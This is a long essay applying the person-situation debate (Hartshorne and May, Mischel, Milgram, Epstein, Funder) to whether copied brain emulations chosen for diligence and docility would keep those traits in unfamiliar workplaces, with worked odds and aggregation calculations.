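# Would a chosen mind keep its traits in a new environment? The person-situation debate and copied human minds

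## Choosing one mind to copy, and what it would mean for its traits to last

The person-situation debate, which has run since the 1960s, is an argument in personality psychology about what determines behaviour. Some psychologists hold that people have lasting tendencies, so that someone who is careful at home will mostly be careful at work, and still careful ten years later. Others hold that circumstances matter more, and that the same person will be careful under one set of rules and incentives and careless under another. In ordinary life, getting this wrong does limited harm, because a firm that misjudges an applicant ends up with one bad employee.

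Choosing the wrong person would matter more if a firm could copy people. Suppose an employer could scan one person's brain, run the result as software, and start as many copies as it had work for. It would choose the person carefully, using evidence from an ordinary human life, such as twenty years of finishing things on time without any trouble with managers. It would then set the copies to work in an environment where no human has worked, on different tasks, for different rewards, and perhaps with far more power than the original held. The employer would want to know whether the copies would keep the traits it chose the person for. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Whole brain emulation*, thinks such software would probably start out with motives similar to those of the original brain, but warns that "it's not clear that those motives would remain" in such an alien environment.

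### Emulations, templates and copies

An emulation is software that reproduces the workings of one human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The template is the person, or the saved state of that person's emulation, from which an employer makes copies. A copy is a running emulation started from a template. It starts with the template's memories and dispositions and then has experiences of its own.

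In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of emulated minds, or "ems", in which an employer can train one em for a job and then copy it a million times. The earliest scans destroy the brain, and the volunteers are people at the peak of their careers. Later scans are of young people, who learn better, so employers have a much shorter working life to judge them by. Most wages go to the copies of about a thousand people, so the choice of those people would determine the character of much of the workforce.

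Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes inside a system, from a simulation, which matches the system's outputs but may not reproduce those causes. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

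This takes away one easy answer to the employer's question. The diary model may behave badly in a new job simply because it never contained the person, but if a faithful emulation does so, the person would probably have done the same, and the employer misjudged the person. On a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson described an emulation as a model that "acts the same in the same situation". That guarantee is useful, but the employer plans to put the copies in a different situation.

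Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, measures about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the Zanichelli report. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's complete wiring in both sexes. Even so, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in September, in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength and delay.

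### Diligence, docility and the people an employer would pick

An employer would want copies that work hard and take direction without being driven or forced. The traits at issue are diligence and docility, because replacing either with supervision or threats would be expensive.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, thought this settled who the copies would be. Writing on the economics site Econlib in June 2016, he asked why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In a July post there, he argued that owners of docile workers need not spend resources on scaring them into compliance. Slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and an employer with a scanner could get the same result by choosing a docile person to copy. Caplan added that employers could run a few dozen trial copies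 to learn what a mind was capable of, and that selection for docility would leave little reason to fear an organised revolt.

Much of Hanson's picture depended on this point. He had challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan replied with 23 quotations and disputed most of them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson set four aside and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19. Six of these came from Caplan's belief that the copies would be literally robot-like. The two men agreed that competition would favour the most productive minds, but they disagreed about which minds those are. Hanson wrote that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that none of the dozens of articles he had used on what goes with productivity claimed that robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. His own list of traits that competition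 would select includes smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and non-neurotic.

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, which people have to different degrees. Psychologists commonly describe personality using five broad traits, the Big Five. Conscientiousness includes orderliness, reliability and hard work, and agreeableness includes cooperation, trust and consideration for others. Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, irritation and low mood. Extraversion is sociability and assertiveness, and openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas. Diligence is part of conscientiousness, but docility, the readiness to accept direction without resistance, doesn't fit within any of the five.

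In *The Future of Slavery*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reported that personality researchers group "docile" with "submissive, dependent, pliant" under passivity. Passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and also positively with agreeableness and negatively with openness. Hanson thought only the link to agreeableness suggests that docile people would work better in most jobs today, because neurotic people are less productive and the effect of openness depends on the job. He added that research on hiring and on slave buying puts little emphasis on docility. He found no data on docility in slaves, though prices in the US South were higher for slaves whose sellers guaranteed that they would not run away.

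This evidence is thin, because Hanson gave the directions of the correlations but not their sizes, and he was an economist reporting a quick reading of other fields. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) complained that the reading had been "a bit too quick" and corrected some of its history. For instance, slaves made up between 25% and 57% of the Southern population, depending on the state, rather than about 10%. But none of Hansen's corrections concerns docility, and the main point, that docility is a blend, needs little precision.

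So two equally docile employees can be docile for different reasons. One might follow instructions because she likes her manager and hates friction, while her colleague does so because he fears what will happen if he refuses. Their employer sees the same behavior in both. If both are copied into a workplace where instructions arrive from an anonymous queue and nobody ever gets fired, the manager she liked and the consequences he feared are gone. Whether either copy keeps obeying depends on its other motives, which a single docility score from the old office doesn't measure.

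The blend also makes the search harder, because Caplan's humble workaholic has to be high in both conscientiousness and passivity. Such people surely exist, but if passivity goes mainly with neuroticism, an employer who screens hard for docility will tend to pick anxious people, and Hanson expects competition to eliminate them.

### Turning a correlation into odds

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how well one measurement predicts another across people. At 0, the first measurement doesn't help predict the second, and at 1 it predicts the second exactly. Here the first might be how hard people work in their old lives, and the second how hard they would work in the new job.

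The number is easier to judge as odds. Take someone who is above the median (the middle person) on the first measurement. If both measurements follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and vary together in the usual normal way, the chance that this person is also above the median on the second is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

We can derive the formula by plotting each person as a point, with one measurement on each axis, and rescaling the plot until the cloud of points is round. The people above the median on the first measurement then fill half the circle, an angle of π. Those above the median on both fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). The chance is the second angle divided by the first.

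But an employer would want someone well above the median, so the last two columns of the table show a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average in the old life (roughly the top 2% of people).

| r | Above the median before: chance of being above it after | Top-2% candidate: chance of being at least average after | Top-2% candidate: chance of scoring as high again |
|---|---|---|---|
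| .1 | 53% | 58% | 4% |
| .3 | 60% | 74% | 7% |
| .5 | 67% | 88% | 12% |
| .7 | 75% | 97% | 20% |
| .9 | 86% | over 99% | 32% |

These illustrative calculations assume normal distributions. Much of the person-situation debate is about which row applies to which kind of measurement. At r = .3, the employer's choice is only a little better than a coin toss on the simple question. At r = .9, the employer can be nearly certain that an outstanding candidate will still be better than average, but the odds are about two to one against the candidate being as outstanding as before, because part of what made the candidate look exceptional was luck or a good fit with the old circumstances, which does not carry over.

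Copying changes what these odds mean for the buyer. If r is .3, a firm that hires 1,000 different people, all above the median in their old lives, can expect about 600 of them to be above it in the new job, and the actual figure will be close to that. A firm that copies one such person 1,000 times has a 60% chance that nearly all of its workers are above the median and a 40% chance that nearly all are below it. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out any differences the copies pick up later. The average result is the same, but the first firm's mistakes are scattered through the staff, where good colleagues can cover for them, while a mistake by the second firm affects nearly every worker. The second firm has the advantage of needing to discover its mistake only once.

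### Four meanings of "the trait lasts"

Even agreeing on a value of r would only partly answer the employer's question, because people mean different things when they say that a trait lasts.

People who say that a mind's traits last may mean several things. They may mean that the mind keeps its rank, so that the most careful person in a group is still the most careful after the move, even if the group as a whole has changed. Psychologists call this rank-order stability and usually measure it with a correlation between two occasions. They may instead mean that the mind keeps its level, so that it makes as few mistakes after the move as it did before. A third meaning is that the mind keeps its pattern of reactions, responding to the same treatment in the same characteristic way. The strictest meaning is that the mind never falls below a required floor, such as a standard that an employer sets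 for the copies.

In an invented example, ten people apply to be the template for a job approving payments. Every large payment must get a second check, and the employer can tolerate at most 2 skipped checks in 1,000. Over a year in an ordinary office, the best of the ten, Ruth, skips 1 in 1,000, the next best skips 3, and the worst skips 40. The employer then runs all ten as emulations in the new workplace, where the backlog never clears and no colleague is waiting for an answer. Everyone now skips ten times as many checks, so Ruth skips 10 in 1,000, the next best 30, and the worst 400. The ten rank in the same order as before, but even Ruth skips five times as many checks as the employer can tolerate.

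Ruth has kept her rank, but she is five times over the limit. The correlation between the old and new figures is exactly 1, because multiplying everyone's figure by the same amount doesn't affect a correlation. A psychologist who studied the ten would report complete rank-order stability, even though the employer would have to take all of them off the job.

Her pattern of reactions may have lasted as well. Suppose Ruth always skipped checks when the backlog grew and nobody was waiting on her. Those conditions came up on a couple of afternoons a year in the old office, but they come up every day in the new one. Her record is now ten times worse, even though she hasn't changed.

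Rank has another drawback for this buyer. It describes one person's place among others, and an employer that runs only copies of Ruth has no others to compare her with. The employer cares about how many checks get skipped. A correlation captures rank, so a high figure for the stability of personality measures something somewhat different from what the employer wants to know. The right meaning of "lasting" depends on the job. For routine work where mistakes do little harm, the level is enough. Where a single failure would do great harm, the floor matters most, but it is the hardest to establish because the person may never have faced an occasion for failure. The guarantee in the slave prices that Hanson looked at was a floor of this kind. Buyers paid extra for a promise that a slave would not run away, and a general reputation for meekness does not amount to that promise.

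There are broadly three positions on what the employer should expect. Those who think circumstances decide behaviour expect the copies to act as almost anyone would in the new workplace, and think the template's record matters little. Those who think character carries over expect copies of a well-chosen template to stay diligent and cooperative on the whole, and to do better than copies of a badly chosen one in any setting. A third group, between these two, thinks a person's pattern of reactions is what lasts, so the employer can predict the copies only in situations like those in which someone has already observed the template. The disagreements are empirical, and concern how well adults keep their traits over decades, whether upheaval changes people, how far supervision hides what they are like, and what power does to them. Copying adds questions that psychology has seldom faced, including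 how far identical minds diverge, how often a rare lapse occurs among millions of copies, and whether an employer could learn all this beforehand by testing copies and replacing them with fresh ones.

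## The case that circumstances decide behaviour

In psychology, situationism is the view that circumstances decide behaviour. An employer who believed this would spend little on finding the right person to copy and a lot on designing the workplace. Situationists rely on two kinds of evidence. Some researchers followed the same people through many settings and found little consistency in their behaviour. Others changed a single feature of a setting, often a small one, and found that a large share of people acted differently.

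### Cheating, lying and stealing among schoolchildren

By the end of the 1920s most American school systems required some teaching of character, on the theory that a child who learned to be honest in class would be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, spent five years measuring how children behaved. According to Fairchild (2006), a doctoral thesis on their inquiry, 10,865 pupils took part in the main studies of deceit, for an average of four hours each. The pupils came from 23 groups, including an orphanage, a village school, crowded city schools and private schools for the well-off.

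Each test offered the children a seemingly safe chance to cheat. In one, the researchers collected the pupils' papers, secretly recorded the answers, and handed the papers back with a key so that the pupils could mark their own work. Any changed answer was evidence of cheating. In another, pupils had to write numbers inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a very good score meant they had peeped. Pupils also reported their own results in athletic contests after a researcher had seen what they could do. Another test had them handle puzzle boxes with coins inside. Questionnaires tested for lying by asking children whether they always did things that hardly any child always does.

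Hartshorne and May published the results in 1928 as *Studies in Deceit*. Honesty on one kind of test predicted honesty on another only weakly, with correlations averaging about .2. As an illustration, the formula given earlier implies that a child who was more honest than the median on one test had about a 56% chance of being above the median on another. The correlations were much higher when two tests offered the same temptation, such as two chances to copy from an answer key. May told a conference in Chicago that year that "habits are specific, and they transfer only to situations that have elements in common."

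That claim is more useful than "traits don't exist", because an employer can use it to decide what to check. On May's view, a template who has finished her work on time for twenty years has a habit of finishing that kind of work on time in that kind of office. Her copies will keep the habit to the extent that the new job resembles the old one, but nobody can say in advance which similarities matter.

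May also reported that pupils cheated more when they were watched less closely. According to Time, he tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school, and 3% of them cheated even when sharp-eyed instructors made it almost impossible. When the instructors left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters "seized their chance". A teacher who had seen these pupils only under close watch would have thought nearly all of them honest.

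The psychologist Theodore Newcomb got a similar result for sociability. He collected daily records of how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations, including how much of the time each boy talked at table or played alone. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts that the average correlation across situations was about .14 and the most common value was zero. Newcomb was shocked, and eventually moved from personality to social psychology.

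A correlation of .2 between two single acts is the right figure for predicting what a person will do once in one situation from what they did once in another, even though defenders of traits make a strong argument that a single act is the wrong thing to measure.

### Mischel's ceiling

In *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel (1968) brought these scattered results together and set off a crisis in the field. He reviewed research on whether questionnaires and clinicians' judgements predicted what people did, and whether behaviour in one setting predicted behaviour in another, covering honesty, aggression, dependency and other kinds of conduct. The correlation between a trait score from a questionnaire and behaviour measured in some other way was usually between .20 and .30. He called this the "personality coefficient", a term he meant critically. At .30, the questionnaire accounts for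 9% of the variation in behaviour between people (the square of the correlation). Apart from a possible exception for intelligence, he wrote, "highly generalized behavioral consistencies have not been demonstrated".

Even Funder (2009), a psychologist who has spent much of his career defending traits, credits the coefficient with getting researchers to ask how large an effect is, when they had mostly asked whether it was statistically significant. Anyone deciding whom to hire or copy needs to know its size.

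Most personality psychologists took the book for an attack on the idea of personality itself, and forty years after it appeared Mischel (2009) was still explaining what it "said and did not say". He recalls a student telling him that a state licensing exam had asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel. He objected that the book's main message was that psychologists have to include the situation in their account of the person. He had never denied that some people are on the whole more sociable or more punctual than others, and he thought such averages useful for many purposes. He called it futile to argue over whether person or situation explains more of the variance.

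He didn't retreat on the central point, though. In the book, he called broad traits "excessively crude, gross units" for describing people, who constantly distinguish between situations and adjust to them. "I would not change those conclusions today," he wrote in 2004. But his later work looked for stability in each person's pattern of adjustment, so he was not quite a situationist, although situationists cite him more than any other author.

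### Milgram's shock machine

Weak correlations show that people are inconsistent, but not that circumstances are the reason. For evidence of that, situationists turn to experiments, above all those Stanley Milgram ran at Yale and first reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963).

Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area for what he called a study of memory, and paid each $4.50. Each man met an accomplice posing as a second volunteer. They drew lots, which Milgram had rigged so that the real volunteer always became the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then sat at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, and felt a sample shock of 45 volts, the only real shock in the session.

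The teacher read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. The teacher had to press the next switch up for every wrong answer. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter gave up to four set replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended when the teacher refused after the fourth reply or had used the 450-volt switch.

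Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled and protested while they did it. Milgram described the procedure to a group of psychiatrists, who predicted that about one person in a thousand would go to the end.

He then varied the procedure, with about 40 people in most versions.

| What Milgram changed | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, heard only through the wall | 65% |
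| Learner's cries audible | 63% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| Run-down office in another town, no visible link to Yale | 48% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | 21% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant does a side task | 93% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 3% |

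The volunteers came from much the same pool each time, so differences in character can't account for a range from 3% to 93%. The version in which people chose the voltage rules out the idea that Milgram had simply found a lot of sadists, because almost nobody wanted to hurt the learner when left to themselves.

People still differed within any one version, however. In the first, 26 men went on and 14 refused, under the same orders in the same room. Situationists tend to focus on the differences between versions and overlook the split within each. An employer choosing one person to copy should care about both, because people's different responses to the same situation mean that it matters who is chosen.

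### What later checks found

No ethics board would now approve Milgram's full procedure, so Jerry Burger, in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's data, 79% of the people who went past that point continued to the maximum of 450 volts, so Burger treated willingness to go past it as a reasonable proxy for full obedience. In his main version, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version. With 40 people in each, chance could explain the difference. Burger had screened out volunteers whom the procedure might harm, so his sample did not quite represent the general public. He also had to infer what his participants would have done at 450 volts.

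*Meta-Milgram* (2014), by Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry, pooled Milgram's data from the 21 versions of his experiment in which obeying meant going to the maximum shock. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed overall, well below the famous 65%, which came from only one version. Eight features of the set-up affected the odds of obeying, including how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how close the teacher was to the learner and to the experimenter, and whether other people pressed the teacher to refuse.

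Perry has also argued, from the recordings and notes in Milgram's archive, that many participants doubted the shocks were real. This weakens the experiments as evidence of human cruelty, because a man who suspects a trick isn't choosing to torture anyone. It does less to weaken the evidence that circumstances affect behaviour, unless doubt was more common in the versions with high obedience. It may have been, to some extent, since it is easier to doubt the pain of a man in the next room than of one whose hand you are holding down.

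John Darley and Daniel Batson tested a milder pressure, hurry, in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a short talk in another building, either on jobs for seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a stranger after two religious men have passed him by. The researchers told some students that they had time to spare, some that they should go straight over, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those told to go straight over and 10% of those told they were late.

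A student's religious outlook didn't predict whether he stopped. More of those on their way to speak about the Samaritan helped, but with only 40 students the study could neither establish nor rule out a real effect. The finding about hurry is firmer, and it is the one an employer should worry about, because people are often in a hurry at work. In a job where the backlog never clears, the copies would always be late, and the template's kindness when he had time to spare would be a poor guide to how they treat anyone who gets in their way.

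The Stanford prison experiment is more famous than either of these, but it should carry no weight. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned students to play guards or prisoners in a mock jail. He stopped the study early when the guards became abusive, and concluded that the role had made them so. For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier searched the archives and interviewed participants. He found that Zimbardo's team had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, and had let them think they were helping to run the study rather than being its subjects. The guards' cruelty therefore came partly from the researchers' instructions. At most, the experiment is another case of people following instructions from scientists, and its records are worse than Milgram's.

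### Harman and Doris: no such thing as an honest person?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nonexistence of Character Traits* (2000) that people should look at situations and stop explaining conduct by character. "We need to abandon all talk of virtue and character," he wrote. Doris, another philosopher, made a narrower claim in *Lack of Character* (2002). He allowed that people have local traits, so that someone may be reliably honest about exam answers and reliably dishonest about expenses, but he denied that they have broad traits, such as general honesty, that show across unlike situations. According to Montmarquet in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, Harman and Doris charge that the ordinary concept of moral character "does not stand up to rigorous empirical test".

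Doris drew practical advice from this. Suppose a colleague who has been flirting with a married person invites them to a late dinner while their spouse is away. Someone who trusts in character accepts, confident of staying faithful. Doris advises declining, because the time to exercise control is before the dinner starts. The equivalent for an employer is to arrange the work so that copies seldom face temptation, and to worry less about whether they would resist it.

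Gopal Sreenivasan made one good reply in *Errors about Errors* (2002), arguing that the honesty tests didn't always measure honesty as the children understood it. A boy may think that loose change in an empty classroom belongs to whoever finds it. If so, he is consistent when he pockets the coins and refuses to copy answers, and the low correlation reflects a disagreement between him and the psychologist about what counts as stealing. This defends the boy's character, but it doesn't help anyone predict his behaviour. An employer who hires him for his honesty won't know in advance what he counts as stealing.

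When the question is whom to copy, a better reply is that steady character may be real but rare. Aristotle thought full virtue uncommon, and nothing in these experiments contradicts him. If, for illustration, 20% of children never cheated and each of the others had a one-half chance of cheating on any given test, the correlation between two tests would be about .17, close to what Hartshorne and May found. Harman would see almost no consistency in such data, but an employer who needs only one person to copy, and can search a whole country, would have many suitable candidates.

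Steady people are hard to identify. On the same assumptions, a child who stays honest on one test has a one in three chance of being from the steady fifth. Ten honest results would make it nearly certain, but only because steady children in the example are steady everywhere by assumption. The 14 men who refused to continue in Milgram's experiment had resisted one experimenter on one afternoon, and no one knows how many of them would have stopped to help the stranger in Darley and Batson's study if they had been late.

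So Harman's conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiments support Doris's more modest claim that, in ordinary people, one kind of good conduct is weak evidence of another. They don't rule out an exceptional person who behaves well in all kinds of situations, the sort an employer would be trying to find.

### When conscientious people give stronger shocks

Even if the employer finds people with the traits it wants, and the traits last, those people may still behave badly in some situations. In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (2015), Laurent Bègue and colleagues found that diligent, agreeable people tended to give stronger electric shocks in a version of Milgram's experiment.

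The obedience experiment was staged as a French television game. Contestants believed they were in the pilot of a new show, in which they had to punish another contestant's wrong answers with shocks of up to 460 volts. The victim was an actor, and a host urged the contestants on in front of a studio audience. In the standard version, about 80% went to the maximum. Eight months later, the researchers telephoned several dozen of the contestants for what they presented as an opinion poll, without mentioning the game. The poll included a standard Big Five questionnaire. People who scored higher on conscientiousness and on agreeableness had been willing to give stronger shocks.

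Personality predicted behaviour in the television studio, which is a problem for situationists because they use this kind of experiment to show that it doesn't. The result is a bigger problem for the employer. Conscientious people do what they have agreed to do, and agreeable people dislike making a scene. Those habits produce good work and pleasant colleagues in most offices, but in the studio they led people to keep pressing the switch.

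Bègue and his colleagues also found that people on the political left gave weaker shocks, as did women who had taken part in rebellious action such as strikes. An employer who screened for people who had gone twenty years without trouble with managers would reject those women.

The sample was small, and contestants had played different versions of the game, which adds noise. The personality scores came after the game, so some people who had obeyed may have described themselves as kind and responsible partly to repair their self-image. The eight-month gap and the disguising of the personality test as a poll make that less likely but don't rule it out. Burger found that people who scored higher on empathic concern were no more likely to refuse. Overall, agreeableness doesn't seem to protect people from obeying harmful orders, and the claim that it makes them more obedient needs to be tested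 again in a larger sample.

Even the weaker claim changes what "safe" means for a diligent, docile mind. Caplan argued that selecting for docility leaves owners little reason to fear a revolt, and none of this contradicts him. The danger is that docile copies will follow harmful orders, as Milgram's obedient men were willing to do. If Ruth's copies are approving payments and are told to waive the second check, a docile copy waives it, and a diligent one does so promptly for every payment in the queue. They do this whether the instruction comes from the owner, a manager who is stealing, or an outsider who has broken into the queue. Docility therefore moves the risk from the worker to whoever gives the orders. The employer wants copies that refuse some orders, but ordinary working life seldom tests that trait, and a search for people who never make trouble tends to screen it out.

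### Wei Dai's argument from unfamiliar conditions

Milgram's experiments, and Darley and Batson's, put ordinary people under unusual pressure for an hour at most. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, argued in 2018 that the problem may go deeper, because human values themselves may work only in conditions like those in which people acquired them. Machine-learning systems often fail on cases unlike the examples they learned from, a problem engineers call distributional shift, and Dai saw no reason to think human values are exempt. If people gained great power very quickly, or entered very strange situations, their values might no longer apply, or might "give essentially random answers". He came to think people probably behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of possible circumstances, and would often behave badly outside it.

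Dai suggested, as part of a remedy, that a safer human judge might be an emulation living in a "familiar, safe, and supportive virtual environment", with other people for company and nobody powerful trying to manipulate it. The employer's plan is nearly the opposite. If Dai is right, many templates would turn out like Ruth, who skipped far more checks in the new workplace though she herself had not changed.

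Dai offered no experiment, only the analogy itself and a few historical cases, such as Nazism and cults, in which some people succeeded in corrupting the values of others. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often or how far from normal life a person has to be. An AI researcher who replied to him thought the analogy weaker than it looks, because image-recognition systems can fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from, while human reasoning has coped well in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved. The researcher agreed that people's quick intuitive judgements would probably go badly wrong outside present conditions, but doubted that careful reasoning would. Dai answered that careful reasoning is often wrong too, at least in the short run, and that a clever enough persuader could exploit it. He later asked for research that would give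 "some empirical evidence as to how much of a problem it really is".

The obedience experiments are about the nearest thing to such evidence, since none of Milgram's volunteers had ever faced a scientist telling them to electrocute a stranger. They give Dai partial support. Decent people behaved badly in an unfamiliar setting, but their behaviour followed a pattern. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry traced the rate of obedience to eight features of the set-up, most of which, such as an insistent authority and a distant victim, are easy to understand in hindsight. An employer might find the equivalent features for its copies, but it would probably have to run the copies first, because psychiatrists who had only read a description of Milgram's procedure underestimated the rate of obedience by a factor of several hundred.

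## The case that character carries over

Defenders of traits accept most of the situationists' numbers but object that the researchers measured single acts. A child got one chance to peep, or a seminary student walked past one doorway, and the researchers asked how well that act predicted another.

### One act and many acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein made this objection in 1979. One act is a poor measure of a person because a bad night or a rude customer can change it completely, while hardly affecting the average of fifty acts. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of David Funder's textbook, compares this to schoolchildren measuring a distance with metre sticks, who lay some sticks too close together and some too far apart. Over a long enough distance, the errors mostly cancel. Psychologists call this averaging "aggregation", and Epstein showed for several kinds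 of response that averaging over more occasions makes a measure more reliable.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from mental testing, gives the rate of improvement. If any two single acts correlate at r across people, the average of n acts correlates with the average of another n acts at

r_n = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r).

The formula follows if each act is the sum of a person's tendency and a chance influence that is different every time. If the total variation between people in single acts is 1, the tendency accounts for r of it, where r is the correlation between two single acts, because the tendency is all that two acts have in common. Chance accounts for the other 1 − r. Averaging n acts leaves the tendency's part unchanged and shrinks the chance part to (1 − r)/n. The correlation between two such averages is the shared part divided by the whole, r / (r + (1 − r)/n), and multiplying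 top and bottom by n gives nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The table shows the results for two illustrative starting correlations. The lower, .2, is about what Hartshorne and May found between different tests of honesty, and the higher, .3, is the top of Mischel's range. The last column uses the odds formula given earlier.

| Acts in each average | Correlation if single acts correlate .2 | Correlation if single acts correlate .3 | In the .3 case: chance that someone above the median in one average is above it in the other |
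|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .30 | 60% |
| 3 | .43 | .56 | 69% |
| 10 | .71 | .81 | 80% |
| 30 | .88 | .93 | 88% |
| 100 | .96 | .98 | 93% |

Mischel and Epstein can both be right, because people who seem erratic when judged by single acts are quite predictable when judged by a month of them.

Aggregation helps much less in predicting a single act. In the .3 case, the average of 30 acts correlates about .53 with the next act, and even perfect knowledge of the person's tendency would only raise that to .55 (the square root of .3). This hardly matters to an employer who pays for the combined output of thousands of acts, but it matters a great deal if one act can empty the company's bank account.

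Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, looked for the same effect in ordinary life. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. Each time, the students recorded how they felt at that moment and whether they were working or relaxing, alone or in conversation, and in a typical or novel situation, for a total of 3,512 reports.

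Single responses were seldom very consistent, but students' averages tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. The three-week stability correlations were .79 for pleasant feelings and .81 for unpleasant ones. A habit of circling high numbers could make a student look stable, so the researchers measured such habits and removed their influence. The correlations fell only to .76 and .77.

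They also found that some students were steadier than others across situations. A student who responded much the same way at work and at leisure, for instance, was also likely to respond much the same way in company and alone. If so, the employer can look for steadiness as well as diligence.

The study is a limited guide to copied minds. Most of the reports were about feelings rather than behavior, and the students rated themselves. "Novel" meant whatever a student found novel during one term at university. The psychologists compared typical and novel situations because a person might have habits for typical situations and none for novel ones. The employer has the same worry, but a new café or an unfamiliar seminar is only a mild test of it.

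### Milgram on Mischel's scale

Epstein did not dispute Mischel's figure for single acts. In 1983, Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer asked whether that figure was small. Situationists had usually credited the situation with all the variation in behaviour that a personality score left unexplained, which was most of it. Funder and Ozer instead used data from famous experiments to calculate the situation's effect directly, as a correlation.

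The conversion is simple. Give each participant a 0 or a 1 according to which version of the experiment he was in, and correlate that number with what he did. Take the drop in full obedience from 65%, with Milgram's learner in the next room, to 30%, when the teacher had to hold his hand on the plate. With groups of equal size, that comes to a correlation of about .35. Funder and Ozer reported these figures, here without their signs:

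| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for arguing a view | Change of attitude | .36 |
| Hurry | Helping a stranger | .39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping a stranger | .38 |
| Distance of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority | Obedience | .36 |

Mischel's critics and allies had by then raised their estimate of the maximum correlation between personality and behaviour from .30 to .40, so the best-known demonstrations of situational influence were about as large as the personality effect that situationists had dismissed. W. W. Norton's textbook cites a 2003 review by Richard and colleagues, which found that the typical situational effect in social psychology was smaller, at .21, with about two-thirds of effects between .06 and .36. For comparison, the correlation between a weather station's elevation and its average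 temperature is −.34, even though altitude clearly affects temperature.

The textbook adds that a correlation of .40 means predicting correctly 70% of the time. That figure is a little high. It applies when the prediction and the outcome are both yes-or-no and each splits people in half. For measurements that follow the bell curve, the odds formula gives 63%.

A bigger problem with putting persons and situations on one scale is that the result for situations depends on how different the situations are. Comparing the same 65% with the 3% who went to the maximum when they chose the voltage themselves gives a correlation of about .65. Funder and Ozer's correlations describe changes to a single feature, within the range that experimenters happened to try. An employer who moves a mind from an office to a software workplace changes nearly everything at once, and no table of past experiments gives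 the size of that effect.

The calculation shows that low correlations don't prove traits are unimportant, though the effect of any particular change of circumstances remains uncertain.

Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, wrote that the debate "ended as a serious scientific conversation decades ago" and that traits "are real and important". One of his arguments is that if people underestimated the power of situations, they would keep being surprised at how easily small changes in the classroom or the home altered what children and spouses did. Instead, they are mostly surprised when large government programmes and carefully designed experiments have disappointing effects. This is a reason for employers not to hire just anyone and rely on the workplace to shape their behaviour.

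The textbook describes the state of the argument more cautiously, saying it "continues to simmer under the surface". But Funder seems right that traits exist. As he points out, the classic studies almost never put the same participant into more than one situation, so they had no way of detecting whether a person behaved consistently.

Although he declared the person-situation debate over, he is much less confident about predicting how someone will react to an unfamiliar situation, which is what the employer needs. At the end of the paper he asks readers to imagine being halfway up Mount Everest, or under enemy fire, or holding a lottery cheque for a hundred million dollars. "How could you possibly know?" he asks about how they would react. He believes that the answer already lies in the reader's personality, and that psychologists should in principle be able to work it out "someday".

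### Caplan's farm animals

In Caplan's scenario, employers pick the most docile minds they can find and copy them. He compares the copied minds to farm animals "bred for docility", whose owners need hardly fear an organised revolt. In his June review on Econlib, he had gone further and expected such ems to "pose no serious threat to mankind even in the long-run".

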